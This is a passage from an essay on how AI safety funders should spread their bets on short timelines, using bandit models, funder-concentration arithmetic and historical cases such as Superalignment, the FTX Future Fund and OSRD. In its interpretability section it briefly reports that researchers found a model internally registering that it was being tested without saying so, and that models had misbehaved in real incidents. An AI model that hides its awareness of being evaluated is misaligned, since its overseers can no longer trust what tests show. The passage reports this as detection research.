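where μ is the machine's true average payoff, γ is the price, and τ is the number of rounds the player uses it before stopping, which can't exceed the number left. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) likewise defines the index using only the player's current beliefs about the machine and the time remaining.

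A simple example shows how the deadline affects the choice between a familiar approach to AI safety and a new one. The familiar approach does 0.5 units of good per round. The new one has a 30% chance of doing 1 unit per round and a 70% chance of doing nothing, and one round is enough to find out which. With m rounds left, the new approach's index is 0.3m / (0.3m + 0.7).

| Rounds left | Index of the new approach | Better choice now |
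|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | New |
| 5 | 0.68 | New |
| 3 | 0.56 | New |
| 2 | 0.46 | Familiar |
| 1 | 0.30 | Familiar |

If a round lasts six months, a funder should try the new approach with 18 months left but not with 12. In the last round, the index equals the approach's expected value, 0.3, with no premium for what the funder might learn. Lattimore shows that the index in his model also falls toward the estimated average as the end approaches. The premium is larger for options the player knows less about, and it grows very slowly with the number of rounds once there are many. Halving a long horizon therefore changes the premium little, but the premium falls sharply over the last few rounds.

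This is the best formal argument for fewer bets on short timelines. However, the player has to choose one machine at a time, while a funder can split money between approaches. Suppose the funder can learn as much from putting 10% of the money into the new approach as from a full trial. With two rounds left, a full trial does 0.95 units of good on average, staying with the familiar approach does 1.0, and the small pilot does 1.13. As the deadline nears, expensive experiments stop being worthwhile well before cheap ones do, though in the last round even the pilot isn't worth funding.

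The slot machine model also adds up the good done in every round. Nelson and Scherer instead consider problems in which one success is enough. Suppose that in the last round the familiar approach has a 50% chance of solving such a problem and the new one has an independent 30% chance. If the funder can afford both, the chance that at least one works is 65%. The reason to fund the second approach is that it may work if the first fails, even though nobody will have time to use what they learn from it.

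Much of the disagreement about how many bets to fund is therefore about how safety work reduces risk. Developers may need only one successful method for controlling a dangerous system, so it is valuable to fund backups. Each exploitable bug fixed in a lab's security does some good, so the best available team should probably get the money first. Other kinds of work depend on each other. Monitoring a model, for example, achieves much less if a thief can copy its weights and run them without the monitor. In that case, funding only the most promising approach is a mistake on any timeline.

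### How many bets can the field afford?

Extra prototypes are worth funding as insurance only if they leave enough money to develop a good design. In Nelson's example with the 40-month deadline, each prototype costs $10 million, and the Air Force needs to keep $50 million in reserve for that development.

| Total budget | Prototypes it can afford | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| $60M | 1 | 40% |
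| $70M | 2 | 64% |
| $80M | 3 | 78% |
| $90M | 4 | 87% |
| $100M | 5 | 92% |

With $60 million, buying a second prototype reduces the chance of success from 40% to zero, because the Air Force can no longer afford to finish any design. With $70 million, a second prototype is well worth buying. Each further prototype adds less, and the fifth raises the chance of success by about five percentage points.

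Splitting a budget can also hurt research without such a sharp threshold. If the budget can fully fund only one of the two earlier approaches, with chances of 50% and 30%, funding the stronger one gives a 50% chance of success. Splitting the money lowers the overall chance to 36% if half the funding gives each approach half its chance, but raises it to 54% if half the funding gives each approach 80% of its chance. So a funder should split a fixed budget when the second half of each grant would achieve much less than the first.

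For small projects, AI safety funders seem well above the threshold. Ten of Coefficient Giving's first-round grants to new organizations would cost at most $20 million, an eighth of its grant to Resolution. These projects are cheap prototypes in Nelson's sense. But eleven grants of Resolution's size would use up nearly all the money that Manifund expects the field's funders to give in 2026, so the field can't run many large efforts in parallel.

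Talent may run out before money does. Scherer's work with Merton Peck on weapons development suggested that adding people to a project speeds it up, but each addition helps less, which is a reason to move some of them to a second project. But if few people can lead a research team, each additional team is likely to be weaker. Suppose the best available leader has a 40% chance of success, the next has 25%, and the third has 10%. With three separate teams, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 60%, compared with 78% if all the leaders were as good as the best. If the three would have more than a 60% chance working together, they should form one team.

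Nobody has good estimates of these numbers for AI safety, but they show why the right number of bets doesn't depend only on how much money is available. On the shortest timelines, funders can't train many new leaders, so a funder who wants ten approaches may get three good teams and seven that mainly take experienced people away from those three.

Putting several approaches in one organization can reduce this problem. Scherer noted in 1966 that parallel projects may share ideas, or may together be large enough to get specialized people and equipment on good terms. He doubted that these savings were usually decisive, since organizations can hire consultants and rent equipment. Both are harder to do when the scarce equipment is a large cluster of AI chips.

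### One large effort: Superalignment

The best-known attempt to solve an AI safety problem with one concentrated effort began in July 2023, when OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team that would try within four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI called the team its "chief basic research bet" and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. OpenAI was optimistic that a "focused, concerted effort" could succeed.

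The plan did need scale. The team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher about as good as a human one, then run it on vast amounts of computing power to improve the alignment of later systems. A dozen small groups could each have studied part of this, but none could have paid for that much computing power.

OpenAI disbanded the team less than a year later, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned. Citing about six anonymous sources, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to its 20% and that executives repeatedly turned down its requests for more chips. One source told him that nobody had defined the promise clearly, so it could have meant 20% a year, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year.

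The team published experiments in which a weaker AI model supervised a stronger one, but according to Kahn's source, a lack of computing power prevented more ambitious work. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. Leike's public account is at least partly consistent with this. He wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power and that the research had become increasingly hard to do.

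The team never got to try its technical plan at the intended scale, so this history doesn't show that the plan was wrong. It does show that a sponsor may lose interest, a risk that Nelson's example leaves out. Several sources said the team's problems worsened after Sutskever took part in the failed attempt to remove OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023, though one said the problems had existed from the start. The team's roughly 25 members worked on several lines of research, but every line depended on the same executives for chips.

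A concentrated effort needs its sponsor's support for as long as the work takes. If the sponsor has a one-in-five chance of withdrawing each year, a four-year project keeps its sponsor to the end 41% of the time, and a two-year project does so 64% of the time. Short timelines help a little because the sponsor has less time to change its mind, but if it does withdraw, there is less time to find another sponsor.

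### How fast do views of the best work change?

A funder can safely concentrate on one approach if today's experts can tell which is best. The history of interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, suggests they often can't. For years, many researchers in the field hoped to reverse-engineer neural networks completely by breaking them into understandable parts and working out how those parts interact.

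Google DeepMind's team moved away from that goal during 2025. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained that the team would instead try to solve problems that lie directly on the path to safe AGI and measure its progress with experiments.

Anthropic made a similar change over the following year. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* on December 3 that the team now concentrates more on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason was that newer models can do harder tasks without writing down their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Another was that Claude and other models had behaved badly in real incidents, and Anthropic needed to find out why.

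The available tools had changed as well. In May 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues) presented a way to translate a model's internal activity into text. One copy of the model describes the activity, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstructions. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers used the method to find cases where the model's internal activity indicated that it was in a test, although it had not written this. Finding such cases is useful for safety even if nobody can fully explain how the network works.

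A funder who bet everything on complete reverse-engineering at the end of 2024 would have seen two of the leading teams change course within two years. But abandoning it in 2026 might also be a mistake. In October, two months before Anthropic's announcement, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence that networks mix unrelated concepts. Researchers had found almost no easily interpretable neurons in the last layer of an early image model. After ordinary improvements to the design, with the same size and training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

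Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis, and it may be wrong. If it is right, the approach that two leading teams have moved away from is more promising now than when they chose it.

These changes support both sides of the argument about short deadlines. Moving from a long-term program to work that produces results within 18 months fits the slot machine model's strategy for when little time is left. But informed people have revised their views so much over the last two years that a single bet for the next two is hard to justify. Funders should therefore drop approaches that can't finish in time and run more of the remaining ones at once. With ten years left, a funder might try ten approaches two at a time. If only four of the ten can produce results within two years, it should start all four now, provided enough good people are available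 to lead them.

The interpretability teams also show that an organization can change direction without a new founder, new staff or a new round of applications. This makes trying approaches one after another more realistic than in the opening example, where the second team started from nothing. But the change Lindsey describes took place over the past year, and a year is half the time left on a 24-month timeline. A funder who relies on grantees to change course should give them money they can redirect without asking permission, and should expect some of them to be too attached to their original idea to redirect it.

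### Do more bets require more funders?

One funder can make several bets, so a case for more bets does not by itself justify more funders. The US Air Force was the buyer for all three of Nelson's prototypes. In 1934, the chemical company DuPont made 81 compounds in the search that led to nylon and took five of them further. The American government alone paid for several routes to the material for an atomic bomb. Scherer wrote that one firm or agency can run parallel approaches, or many firms can each pursue their own.

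Adding funders doesn't necessarily add bets, since several can back the same agenda. But extra funders make that agenda less likely to collapse when one withdraws, which might have helped Superalignment.

A central funder could even be better at running parallel bets. It can see which approaches already have a team, avoid paying for the same one twice, and move money quickly to whichever works. Separate funders can do this only if they tell each other what they are funding and why.

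But the central funder also has to be willing to back approaches its own staff think are unlikely to work. Scherer warned in 1966 that parallel projects within one organization tend to follow the ideas its leaders favor, so they may all fail together.

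## Can one funder spread its bets widely enough?

A central funder can guard against the shared failures that Scherer described by funding research programs that contradict each other. This is the strongest defense of centralized funding, but it fails if the programs still share a mistaken belief, because their errors are then correlated.

### How Coefficient hedges

Coefficient Giving hedges by having one team plan for short timelines and the others plan for a range of timelines. The head of its AI safety grantmaking is unsure when transformative AI will arrive and thinks most of the work is worth doing even if AI takes a long time to get there.

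Coefficient Giving's largest grants also support different kinds of work. Besides the $160 million for Resolution's alignment research, it reports that its grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI. Redwood's control methods matter most if alignment research fails, and Epoch's data is useful either way. But the three grants total almost $300 million. Most of the grants above $20 million that Coefficient has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from 2026, so a single misjudgment now wastes more money than it used to.

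In its 2025 appeal for more funders, Coefficient Giving explained that Good Ventures, its largest funding partner, sometimes declines opportunities that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, including some conservative groups working on AI policy. Such groups also benefit from having recognizably conservative donors, just as a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Coefficient can't replace those donors by adding another internal team.

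The appeal also admits that Coefficient was too slow to act on the view that more capable AI models were making technical safety research more productive. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already funding some of that research independently, and Coefficient was glad of it. But the smaller fund could fill only part of the gap. Even in 2025, it gave only about a tenth as much as Coefficient's technical safety team, which was catching up by then.

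### Two funders or one twice as big?

In July 2026, an adviser to wealthy donors argued that two funders of Coefficient's size would be better than one twice as large. He was writing about what to do with a possible windfall of $37 billion or more from people who got rich from AI.

His main reason is that every funder has blind spots. He thinks capable people are more likely to catch each other's mistakes if they work in separate organizations than if they share an office. A scandal or loss of assets at a dominant funder would also affect the whole field at once. Such a funder also has to judge $100 million grants alongside $100,000 ones, which call for different levels of speed, scrutiny and risk tolerance.

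He concedes several drawbacks. New funders would probably poach experienced grantmakers from existing ones, and if they all hired from the same circles, they might add few new views. Their grants would be worse at first. Two funders might also fund the same project, or one might fund a harmful project that the other had refused. He still thinks the benefits are greater, but he tells readers to discount his argument because he runs an advisory firm and a small global health fund, both of which could gain if donors spread their money.

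He describes the choice as a tradeoff between the short term and the long term, which weakens his case if timelines are short. If a new foundation needs two years to become good at grantmaking and transformative AI is two years away, the field gets the drawbacks of a new funder but never the benefit. His practical advice suits a short deadline better. He wants donors to expand funders that already give tens of millions of dollars a year, and to start new ones mainly if they have very large sums to give.

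### What independence adds, and what competence adds

A simple example can test his claim. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates. A funder's "worldview" here means the beliefs that all its grants depend on, such as how far AI companies will cooperate with safety researchers. Suppose the worldview is wrong with probability 0.4, in which case every bet fails. If it is right, each bet succeeds with probability 0.3, independently of the others. With six bets, the chance of at least one success is

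0.6 × (1 − 0.7⁶) = 0.53

Now suppose two equally good funders with independent worldviews make three bets each. Each has a chance of 0.6 × (1 − 0.7³) = 0.394 of at least one success, and the chance that at least one of the two funders succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.394)² = 0.63

The table adds some other arrangements. The weaker funder's worldview is wrong with probability 0.7.

| Who makes the bets | Number of bets | Chance of at least one success |
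|---|---|---|
| One funder | 6 | 0.53 |
| One funder, twice as big | 12 | 0.59 |
| Two equally good funders | 3 each | 0.63 |
| Two equally good funders, each as big as the first | 6 each | 0.78 |
| A good funder and a weaker one | 3 each | 0.51 |
| A good funder and a weaker one | 5 and 1 | 0.54 |

The single funder's chance of success can never exceed 0.60, however many bets it makes, because its worldview is wrong 40% of the time. Splitting the original six bets between two good funders therefore raises the chance of success more than doubling the single funder's budget would.

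Independence adds 10 percentage points here, but replacing the second funder with the weaker one takes away 12. The second funder can be worse than the first, and an even split is still better than a single funder as long as the second funder's worldview is wrong less than about 66% of the time. Even the weaker funder in the table is worth including if it makes only one of the six bets.

Six bets by good funders produce 1.08 successes on average, whether one funder makes them all or two independent funders split them. With two funders, the bets are less likely to all succeed or all fail together, which helps with problems that a single success can solve. Where each success adds a little safety, only the funders' competence matters, and giving half the bets to the weaker funder lowers the average to 0.81.

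The calculation also assumes that the two worldviews are unrelated, which is unlikely if the funders read the same forecasts and hire each other's staff. If there is a 50% chance that the second funder simply shares the first one's worldview, the chance of success falls from 0.63 to 0.58.

Two teams within one organization can get part of the same benefit. Suppose both teams rely on a belief of their leaders that has an 80% chance of being right, and each team also has its own beliefs, which have a 75% chance of being right. Each team's whole worldview then has a 60% chance of being right, as before. With three bets each, the chance of at least one success is 0.59, so internal hedging provides more than half of the gain from a fully independent funder. In practice, the gain depends on how many beliefs the teams share, which outsiders can't easily find out. Coefficient has announced that its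 teams hedge across timelines, but it hasn't announced whether they also hedge across other views, such as how far to trust AI companies.

### Why grantees can't all find other funders

The adviser considers funding too concentrated if no one else could become a grantee's main funder should the current one stop giving. This is usually true of the largest grantees. Manifund estimates that in 2026 only two other funders, the OpenAI Foundation and Longview, will each give more in total than Coefficient gave Resolution in one grant.

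Dependence on one funder can narrow the range of bets even if the funder wants variety. The adviser has sat in strategy meetings where organizations asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. If researchers propose only what they expect a funder to like, the funder never sees the alternatives, and its staff think its portfolio is more diverse than it is.

Many of Coefficient's top grantees want less than half of their money to come from any one source. When another donor gives such a group a dollar, Coefficient can often add about a dollar more. But this limit can delay funding, because the grantee may have to wait for a second donor after the first has agreed.

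The whole field can't follow this rule while one funder provides most of its money. If Coefficient supplies 54% of the total, it supplies 54% of the average grantee's budget, weighted by size. Small organizations can get below half only if others stay above it. If every grantee kept Coefficient's share below half, Coefficient could give no more than everyone else combined, or about $850 million on Manifund's figures. Roughly $150 million of its planned giving would then go unspent. Money from governments, companies and donors that Manifund doesn't count would raise this limit.

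### One approval or two?

More funders give a project more chances of approval, which helps bad projects as well as good ones. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1986) compares a "polyarchy", in which a project goes ahead if either of two fallible judges approves it, with a "hierarchy", in which both have to approve.

Suppose each of two judges approves 70% of good projects and 30% of bad ones, and that the judges err independently. A good project has a 91% chance (1 − 0.3²) of getting at least one approval and a 49% chance (0.7²) of getting both. The table also shows two mixed arrangements.

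| What a project needs | Good projects funded | Bad projects funded |
|---|---|---|
| Approval from a single judge | 70% | 30% |
| Approval from either of two judges | 91% | 51% |
| Approval from both judges | 49% | 9% |
| Approval from two of three judges | 78% | 22% |
| Approval from either of two funders, each with two judges who must agree | 74% | 17% |

The best rule depends on how much harm a bad project does. Suppose good and bad proposals are equally common. If a bad project does as much harm as a good one does good, the first three rules are equally valuable. If it does half as much harm, approval from either judge should be enough, because the extra good projects more than make up for the extra bad ones. If it does twice as much harm, requiring both approvals is best, and letting either judge approve does more harm than good.

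In *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) added committees and the cost of evaluating projects. They worked out the best size for each arrangement and how many committee members should have to agree. In the example, a majority of three makes fewer errors of both kinds than a single judge, but it needs two or three evaluations of every proposal, which lengthens the queue for a funder with a backlog.

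The last row of the table is the most relevant to AI safety. A typical Coefficient grant needs the investigator and one other person to agree, so it resembles a hierarchy of two. If a second funder used the same rule and judged independently, the two funders together would fund more good projects and fewer bad ones than a single judge would. So each funder can be strict while good projects still get a second chance, though this takes up to four people per proposal.

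Who holds authority also matters more when it is concentrated. Athenarium's *Bureaucratic conniptions* describes Stiglitz and Sah's finding that centralized organizations are more likely than decentralized ones to choose very many or very few good managers. On a two-year timeline, there may be no time to replace a poor leader, so the case for a central funder depends heavily on how good its current leaders are.

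### When the most optimistic funder decides

The danger of letting any one funder approve a project grows with the number of funders. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes a group of people who all want the best for everyone and can each act alone. They disagree only because they make different errors in estimating the value of an action. A harmful action will be taken if even one of them mistakenly judges it to be beneficial. In 1859, for example, many people could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia. One landowner, Thomas Austin, released some because he thought a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

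If each of N funders has a probability p of mistaking a harmful project for a good one, the chance that somebody funds it is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ

In the paper's main example, the project's true value is −1, and the funders' estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 1. Each funder then has a 16% chance of thinking the project is beneficial. If the true value is −2, the chance is about 2%. The table extends the calculation to 13 funders, the number in Manifund's count, and to 40, roughly the number of Speculators at the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

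| Funders who can act alone | Chance that someone funds a project worth −1 | Chance that someone funds a project worth −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% |
| 2 | 29% | 4% |
| 4 | 50% | 9% |
| 13 | 89% | 26% |
| 40 | over 99% | 60% |

These figures assume that the harmful project approaches every funder and that the funders' errors are independent. Independent errors also made the two-funder portfolio attractive. If funders think alike, it is less likely that one of them will back a good project the others missed, but also less likely that one will back a project the others consider dangerous.

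Bostrom and colleagues propose three kinds of remedy. People can share their information and reasoning before anyone acts. They can also raise their own standards for acting, since whoever is about to act alone is probably the most optimistic member of the group. In one version of the model, each person should act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54 in a group of two, or more than 1 in a group of four. People can also defer to the group by following existing laws and customs, holding a majority vote, or imagining how the vote would go.

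The adviser is not quite right that none of the paper's remedies gives the power to a single decision-maker. The paper considers a rule under which only the tallest person in the group may act, and in the model this works almost as well as the more complicated remedies. Height is arbitrary, so the same result would hold for a central funder that was no better than the rest. But Bostrom and colleagues dislike the rule because nothing corrects the tallest person's biases, and a majority vote does better in their model.

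The opposite problem arises when every member of a group can block an action, because the most pessimistic member then decides and good projects fail. This can happen when several funders will each pay only if the others do. A dominant funder nearly has such a veto over any project too expensive for the others, even though nobody gave it one.

Critics doubt that the curse should worry people much. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* argues that it mainly affects people who act on their own estimates without allowing for the chance that they are wrong. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that many people who defied their contemporaries turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that they can't show their principle would have improved history. They mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most people with the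 same access presumably opposed leaking them. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that the curse may have helped in periods when other pressures discouraged independent action too much.

Both sides could be right about different grants. If the worst a grant could do is waste $50,000, one enthusiastic funder should be enough. If it might help someone build a weapon or greatly speed up AI development, others should have a chance to object, even with little time left.

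Such a check can be quick. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, a philanthropic fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had more than 100 regrantors. Its staff screened their proposed grants mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and effects on the community, and typically approved them within 72 hours. Suppose a similar screen blocks 80% of bad projects and wrongly blocks 5% of good ones. Combined with the rule that either of two judges can approve a project, it would let through 86% of good projects and 10% of bad ones. These rates are invented, but they show why a separate check for harm can be better than requiring everyone to agree that a project is good.

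### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

A central funder can also make grants that others consider harmful. In March 2017, Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $30 million over three years for OpenAI, which was still a small nonprofit. OpenAI had asked about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a broader partnership in which Holden Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work.

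Open Philanthropy (2017) made an early argument from short timelines. It argued that if transformative AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy thought it could achieve more by working closely with such a company than by supporting any particular line of research.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed close personal ties to OpenAI. Two of its technical advisers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were OpenAI researchers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. Open Philanthropy consulted other organizations too, but advisers who work for the grantee can't give an independent second opinion, however honest they are.

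The grant was also larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined, according to Hoffman (2017) in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*. He argued that OpenAI gained mainly an endorsement, since the money couldn't have mattered much to it.

Later critics thought the money did matter. OpenAI spent $7.9 million on cloud computing in 2017, a quarter of its expenses. Its total spending was therefore about $32 million, so the grant's $10 million a year was a substantial addition. In 2023, a commenter on *What did AI Safety’s specific funding of AGI R&D labs lead to?* asked whether the grant had sped up OpenAI slightly and so helped start a dangerous race. Another commenter's instinct was that a 0.1% speedup would do more harm than a 5% greater focus on safety would do good, but they thought the reverse was possible.

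Moskovitz, whose fortune provided most of Open Philanthropy's funding, is effectively certain that OpenAI would have started without the grant. He thinks it would most likely have raised its next round sooner and become a for-profit company earlier, or received more from its other early donors. He hopes the grant slowed AI development and is very skeptical that it had the opposite effect. He says one benefit was that Karnofsky encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but he isn't sure what he can legally share about the benefits.

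The board seat didn't give safety advocates lasting influence. Karnofsky left because his wife had co-founded Anthropic, a competitor, and the directors most associated with AI safety lost their seats after the board failed to remove OpenAI's chief executive in November 2023. Some critics conclude that the grant was obviously a mistake from the start. Others still think the seat was worth $30 million and that the mistake was failing to keep it.

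Nobody can settle this without knowing what OpenAI would have done otherwise. But the case weakens the claim that a central funder protects the field from the unilateralist's curse, since one funder could make this grant alone despite outside criticism. It doesn't show that having more funders would have prevented the grant. If Moskovitz is right, other donors might have supplied the money and asked for less in return. A reviewer with no ties to OpenAI and the authority to stop the grant would have been a better safeguard than another funder.

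### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The FTX Future Fund began in February 2022 and quickly became one of the largest funders in its field. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including about $20 million for work on AI. Regrantors made 168 of the 262, but these were worth only $31 million. The fund's own staff chose 25, worth $73 million, and the rest came from an open call.

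In November FTX collapsed amid allegations of fraud. Fortune's *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (2022) reported that the fund's team resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honor many grants it had promised. According to *Cryptocurrency Unsafe for AI*, which cites *The New York Times*, FTX had given or promised more than $530 million to over 70 AI-related organizations. That is many times what the Future Fund had spent on AI by June, so most of it was probably not grants from the fund. The Deep Dive's *Future Fund Beneficiaries Still Scrambling Months After FTX Collapse* reported that, months later, some grantees had no funding and others feared they would have to return the money they had received.

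Many people concluded that organizations should not rely on one funder. The adviser who now wants two Coefficients made this point that same month, in *What might FTX mean for effective giving and EA funding*. He worried about groups that recruit new donors, because most such groups depended on Open Philanthropy.

But the Future Fund was the kind of second large funder that advocates of diversification want. For less than nine months it made the field less dependent on Open Philanthropy, and some organizations presumably hired people or made plans because of its promises. When it failed, those organizations were better off if they could still turn to Open Philanthropy. Moskovitz later cited the loss of the Future Fund and his own shorter timelines as reasons to think that he and his colleagues were spending too little on existential risks.

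The regrantors offered no protection, because all their budgets came from FTX. A field needs independent sources of money as well as independent judgment. A hundred people can correct each other's mistakes about which projects to fund, but when one fortune pays for all their grants, its collapse leaves every grantee without funding at once.

Better scrutiny of donors would give grantees only limited protection. Moskovitz predicts that the community will again fail to identify and stop a scandal in time, because removing someone powerful is very hard without clear proof of wrongdoing. If he is right, grantees should plan for the loss of a funder even when they have no reason to distrust it.

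Suppose each funder has a 10% chance of collapsing before transformative AI arrives. A grantee with one funder has a 10% chance of losing its whole budget. If two independent funders each pay half, the chance of losing everything falls to 1%, and there is an 18% chance of losing half. The average loss is the same, but an organization can often survive on half its budget. If it closes when transformative AI is two years away, it may not have time to rebuild.

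This works only if the two funders are financially independent, and a fall in AI shares could hurt several of the field's largest donors at once. A donor whose wealth comes from another industry would therefore make grantees' funding more secure, even if that donor chose the same projects.

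## What happened when earlier emergencies forced the choice?

Invented probabilities can show how speed, errors and independence affect a set of grants, but they can't show how real organizations behave in an emergency. The best-documented example of that is American research in the Second World War, when a few scientists took control of a large budget because they thought the usual channels were too slow. The COVID-19 pandemic and the recession of 2008 and 2009 are other examples.

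### A few scientists take over wartime research

In June 1940, as France was collapsing, the engineer Vannevar Bush proposed to President Roosevelt that civilian scientists work on weapons. About two weeks later, Roosevelt created a committee of eight with Bush in charge, and in 1941 he expanded it into the Office of Scientific Research and Development (OSRD). According to *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model* (Gross and Sampat, 2022), OSRD spent about $536 million, or more than $9 billion in 2022 money, on over 2,500 contracts.

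Some people complained that a small group had gone around the established channels to grab money and authority. Bush agreed that it had, and wrote that this was the only way to launch a broad program rapidly and on an adequate scale (quoted in Gross and Sampat, 2021, *Crisis Innovation Policy from World War II to COVID-19*).

OSRD's leaders set its priorities. For weapons, its specialist sections drew up proposals with military officers, the committee voted on them every week, and Bush made the final decision. Weapons ideas rarely came from scientists outside the organization. In medicine, researchers could submit their own proposals, which panels of experts graded. OSRD could review a project within a week, and researchers almost always started work under a letter of intent, weeks or months before signing a contract. The contracts stated an objective but let the researchers choose the method.

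The money was highly concentrated too. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) received 23% of OSRD's research spending, and the California Institute of Technology 17%. More than 90% of the total went to ten states. OSRD favored whoever could produce good results soonest, even if that was unfair to other institutions or cost more. Senator Harley Kilgore objected that relying on elite institutions would limit the range of useful ideas and so delay the end of the crisis.

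Most historians and officials consider OSRD a success, but that judgment calls for caution because much of the record comes from the people who ran OSRD, and Gross and Sampat warn that some of them had policy agendas. People also study wartime programs because they succeeded. Suppose central programs achieve something spectacular 20% of the time and nothing otherwise, while dispersed ones always do a moderate amount of good. Historians would write mostly about the spectacular successes, and their readers would conclude that central programs nearly always work. *The Economics of Crisis Innovation Policy* (Gross and Sampat, 2021) includes whether there are examples of failed crisis programs in its list of open questions for economists.

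### When does it make sense to concentrate research?

OSRD didn't concentrate everything. Gross and Sampat describe a tradeoff in choosing who should do the research. The leading scientists produce better work on average, but a wider group is more likely to include someone with an unusual idea that turns out to be very valuable. They conclude that concentration becomes more attractive if researchers outside the leading institutions are much less capable, if the work is hard to divide, or if it is hard to tell good results from bad ones.

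Radar research was hard to divide because every part of the system affected the others. OSRD therefore put most of it in a single laboratory at MIT, which began in November 1940 with about 20 scientists and eventually employed nearly 4,000 people. OSRD's leaders rejected a suggestion to divide the work among several universities because they thought this would make the laboratory less efficient and complicate security. They did move research on jamming enemy radar to Harvard, because that work had different aims and needed stricter secrecy.

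Japan's capture of Java in 1942 cut off nearly all of America's quinine, the standard malaria treatment. The search for substitutes was easy to divide because separate laboratories could each make and test compounds. OSRD's medical committee supported tests of more than 14,000 compounds in animals and 80 in humans. More than 100 firms and institutions contributed information, many of the firms without a formal contract. A central survey cataloged the compounds, which helped the committee find gaps and avoid needless duplication.

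This search found chloroquine, which became a major treatment after the war but came too late to help during it. The army relied instead on atabrine, which was already on sale before the war but had unpleasant side effects that made soldiers reluctant to take it. Researchers established in 1943 that it was safe and effective, General MacArthur ordered his troops to use it, and malaria cases fell sharply by 1944. In the few years available, making an existing drug usable helped more than discovering a better one.

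AI safety includes both kinds of work. Many small teams can separately test models for dangerous abilities or study their internal workings, but a plan that requires training a very large model needs one organization with a lot of computing power. It is also unclear how capable researchers outside the leading groups are. The regrantors who funded Timaeus early found a team that a large foundation would have taken longer to assess, but one team is weak evidence of how capable other outside researchers are.

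The third condition seems to favor concentration because the quality of alignment research is often hard to judge, but that also makes it hard to identify the best researchers. Bush could choose leading physicists because they had long records of results that others had checked. His laboratories also found out quickly whether they were succeeding. The MIT group was testing radar sets from the roofs of university buildings by January 1941, two months after it started, and the army and navy could say what they needed the sets to do. AI safety has no comparable test for whether a system much smarter than people will behave as intended.

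These conditions concern who should do the research, which is a separate question from who should pay for it. OSRD alone paid for both the concentrated radar laboratory and much of the dispersed malaria search. Several funders could also support one large laboratory together, so favoring a few large research groups doesn't require favoring a single funder.

### Two slow years before the Manhattan Project

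The American government's first attempt at uranium research was centralized and slow. It came before the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs and which people often cite as proof of what a central authority can do in an emergency. According to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*, scientists first approached the army and navy, which offered no money. In October 1939, after a warning from Albert Einstein and others, President Roosevelt set up a committee to study uranium. *Limited Government Funding*, from an online history of the Manhattan Project, reports that the committee recommended buying four tons of graphite and fifty tons of uranium oxide. The government first spent money in February 1940, when it provided $6,000.

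*A Push From Lawrence*, from the same history, notes that in 1939 and 1940 private foundations paid for most of the university research on separating uranium and producing a chain reaction. Scientists thought the government was moving too slowly.

A British report finally changed this in 1941, when a group of scientists known as the MAUD Committee concluded that a bomb was feasible. The Nuclear Museum credits the report with getting the United States to take charge. Bush presented the findings to Roosevelt on October 9, and the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb* notes that he did so without waiting for an American committee to finish confirming them. Roosevelt told him to proceed.

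The first bomb test came in July 1945, 45 months after that meeting and 69 months after Roosevelt set up the uranium committee. About a third of the 69 months therefore passed before the government committed itself. Making one committee responsible did not prevent this delay, because its members had little money and doubted that the work was urgent.

The delay may have been partly reasonable. Bush's colleagues disagreed about whether fission would matter in the war, and in 1940 a large program would have competed with radar for the same physicists. But the Americans learned that a bomb was feasible partly because Britain had investigated it separately. If every scientist had depended on the American committee, the evidence that persuaded Roosevelt might have come much later. Once Roosevelt was persuaded, Bush could act quickly because he had direct access to the president and did not need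 another review.

### Five routes to a bomb

By late 1941 the main obstacle was producing enough material for a bomb. Natural uranium contains only a little of the form that fissions easily, and nobody knew how to separate it in large quantities. OSRD supported three separation methods: pumping uranium gas through barriers (gaseous diffusion), spinning it in centrifuges, and sorting the atoms with magnets. It also supported two kinds of reactor that would turn ordinary uranium into plutonium, using either graphite or heavy water to slow the neutrons.

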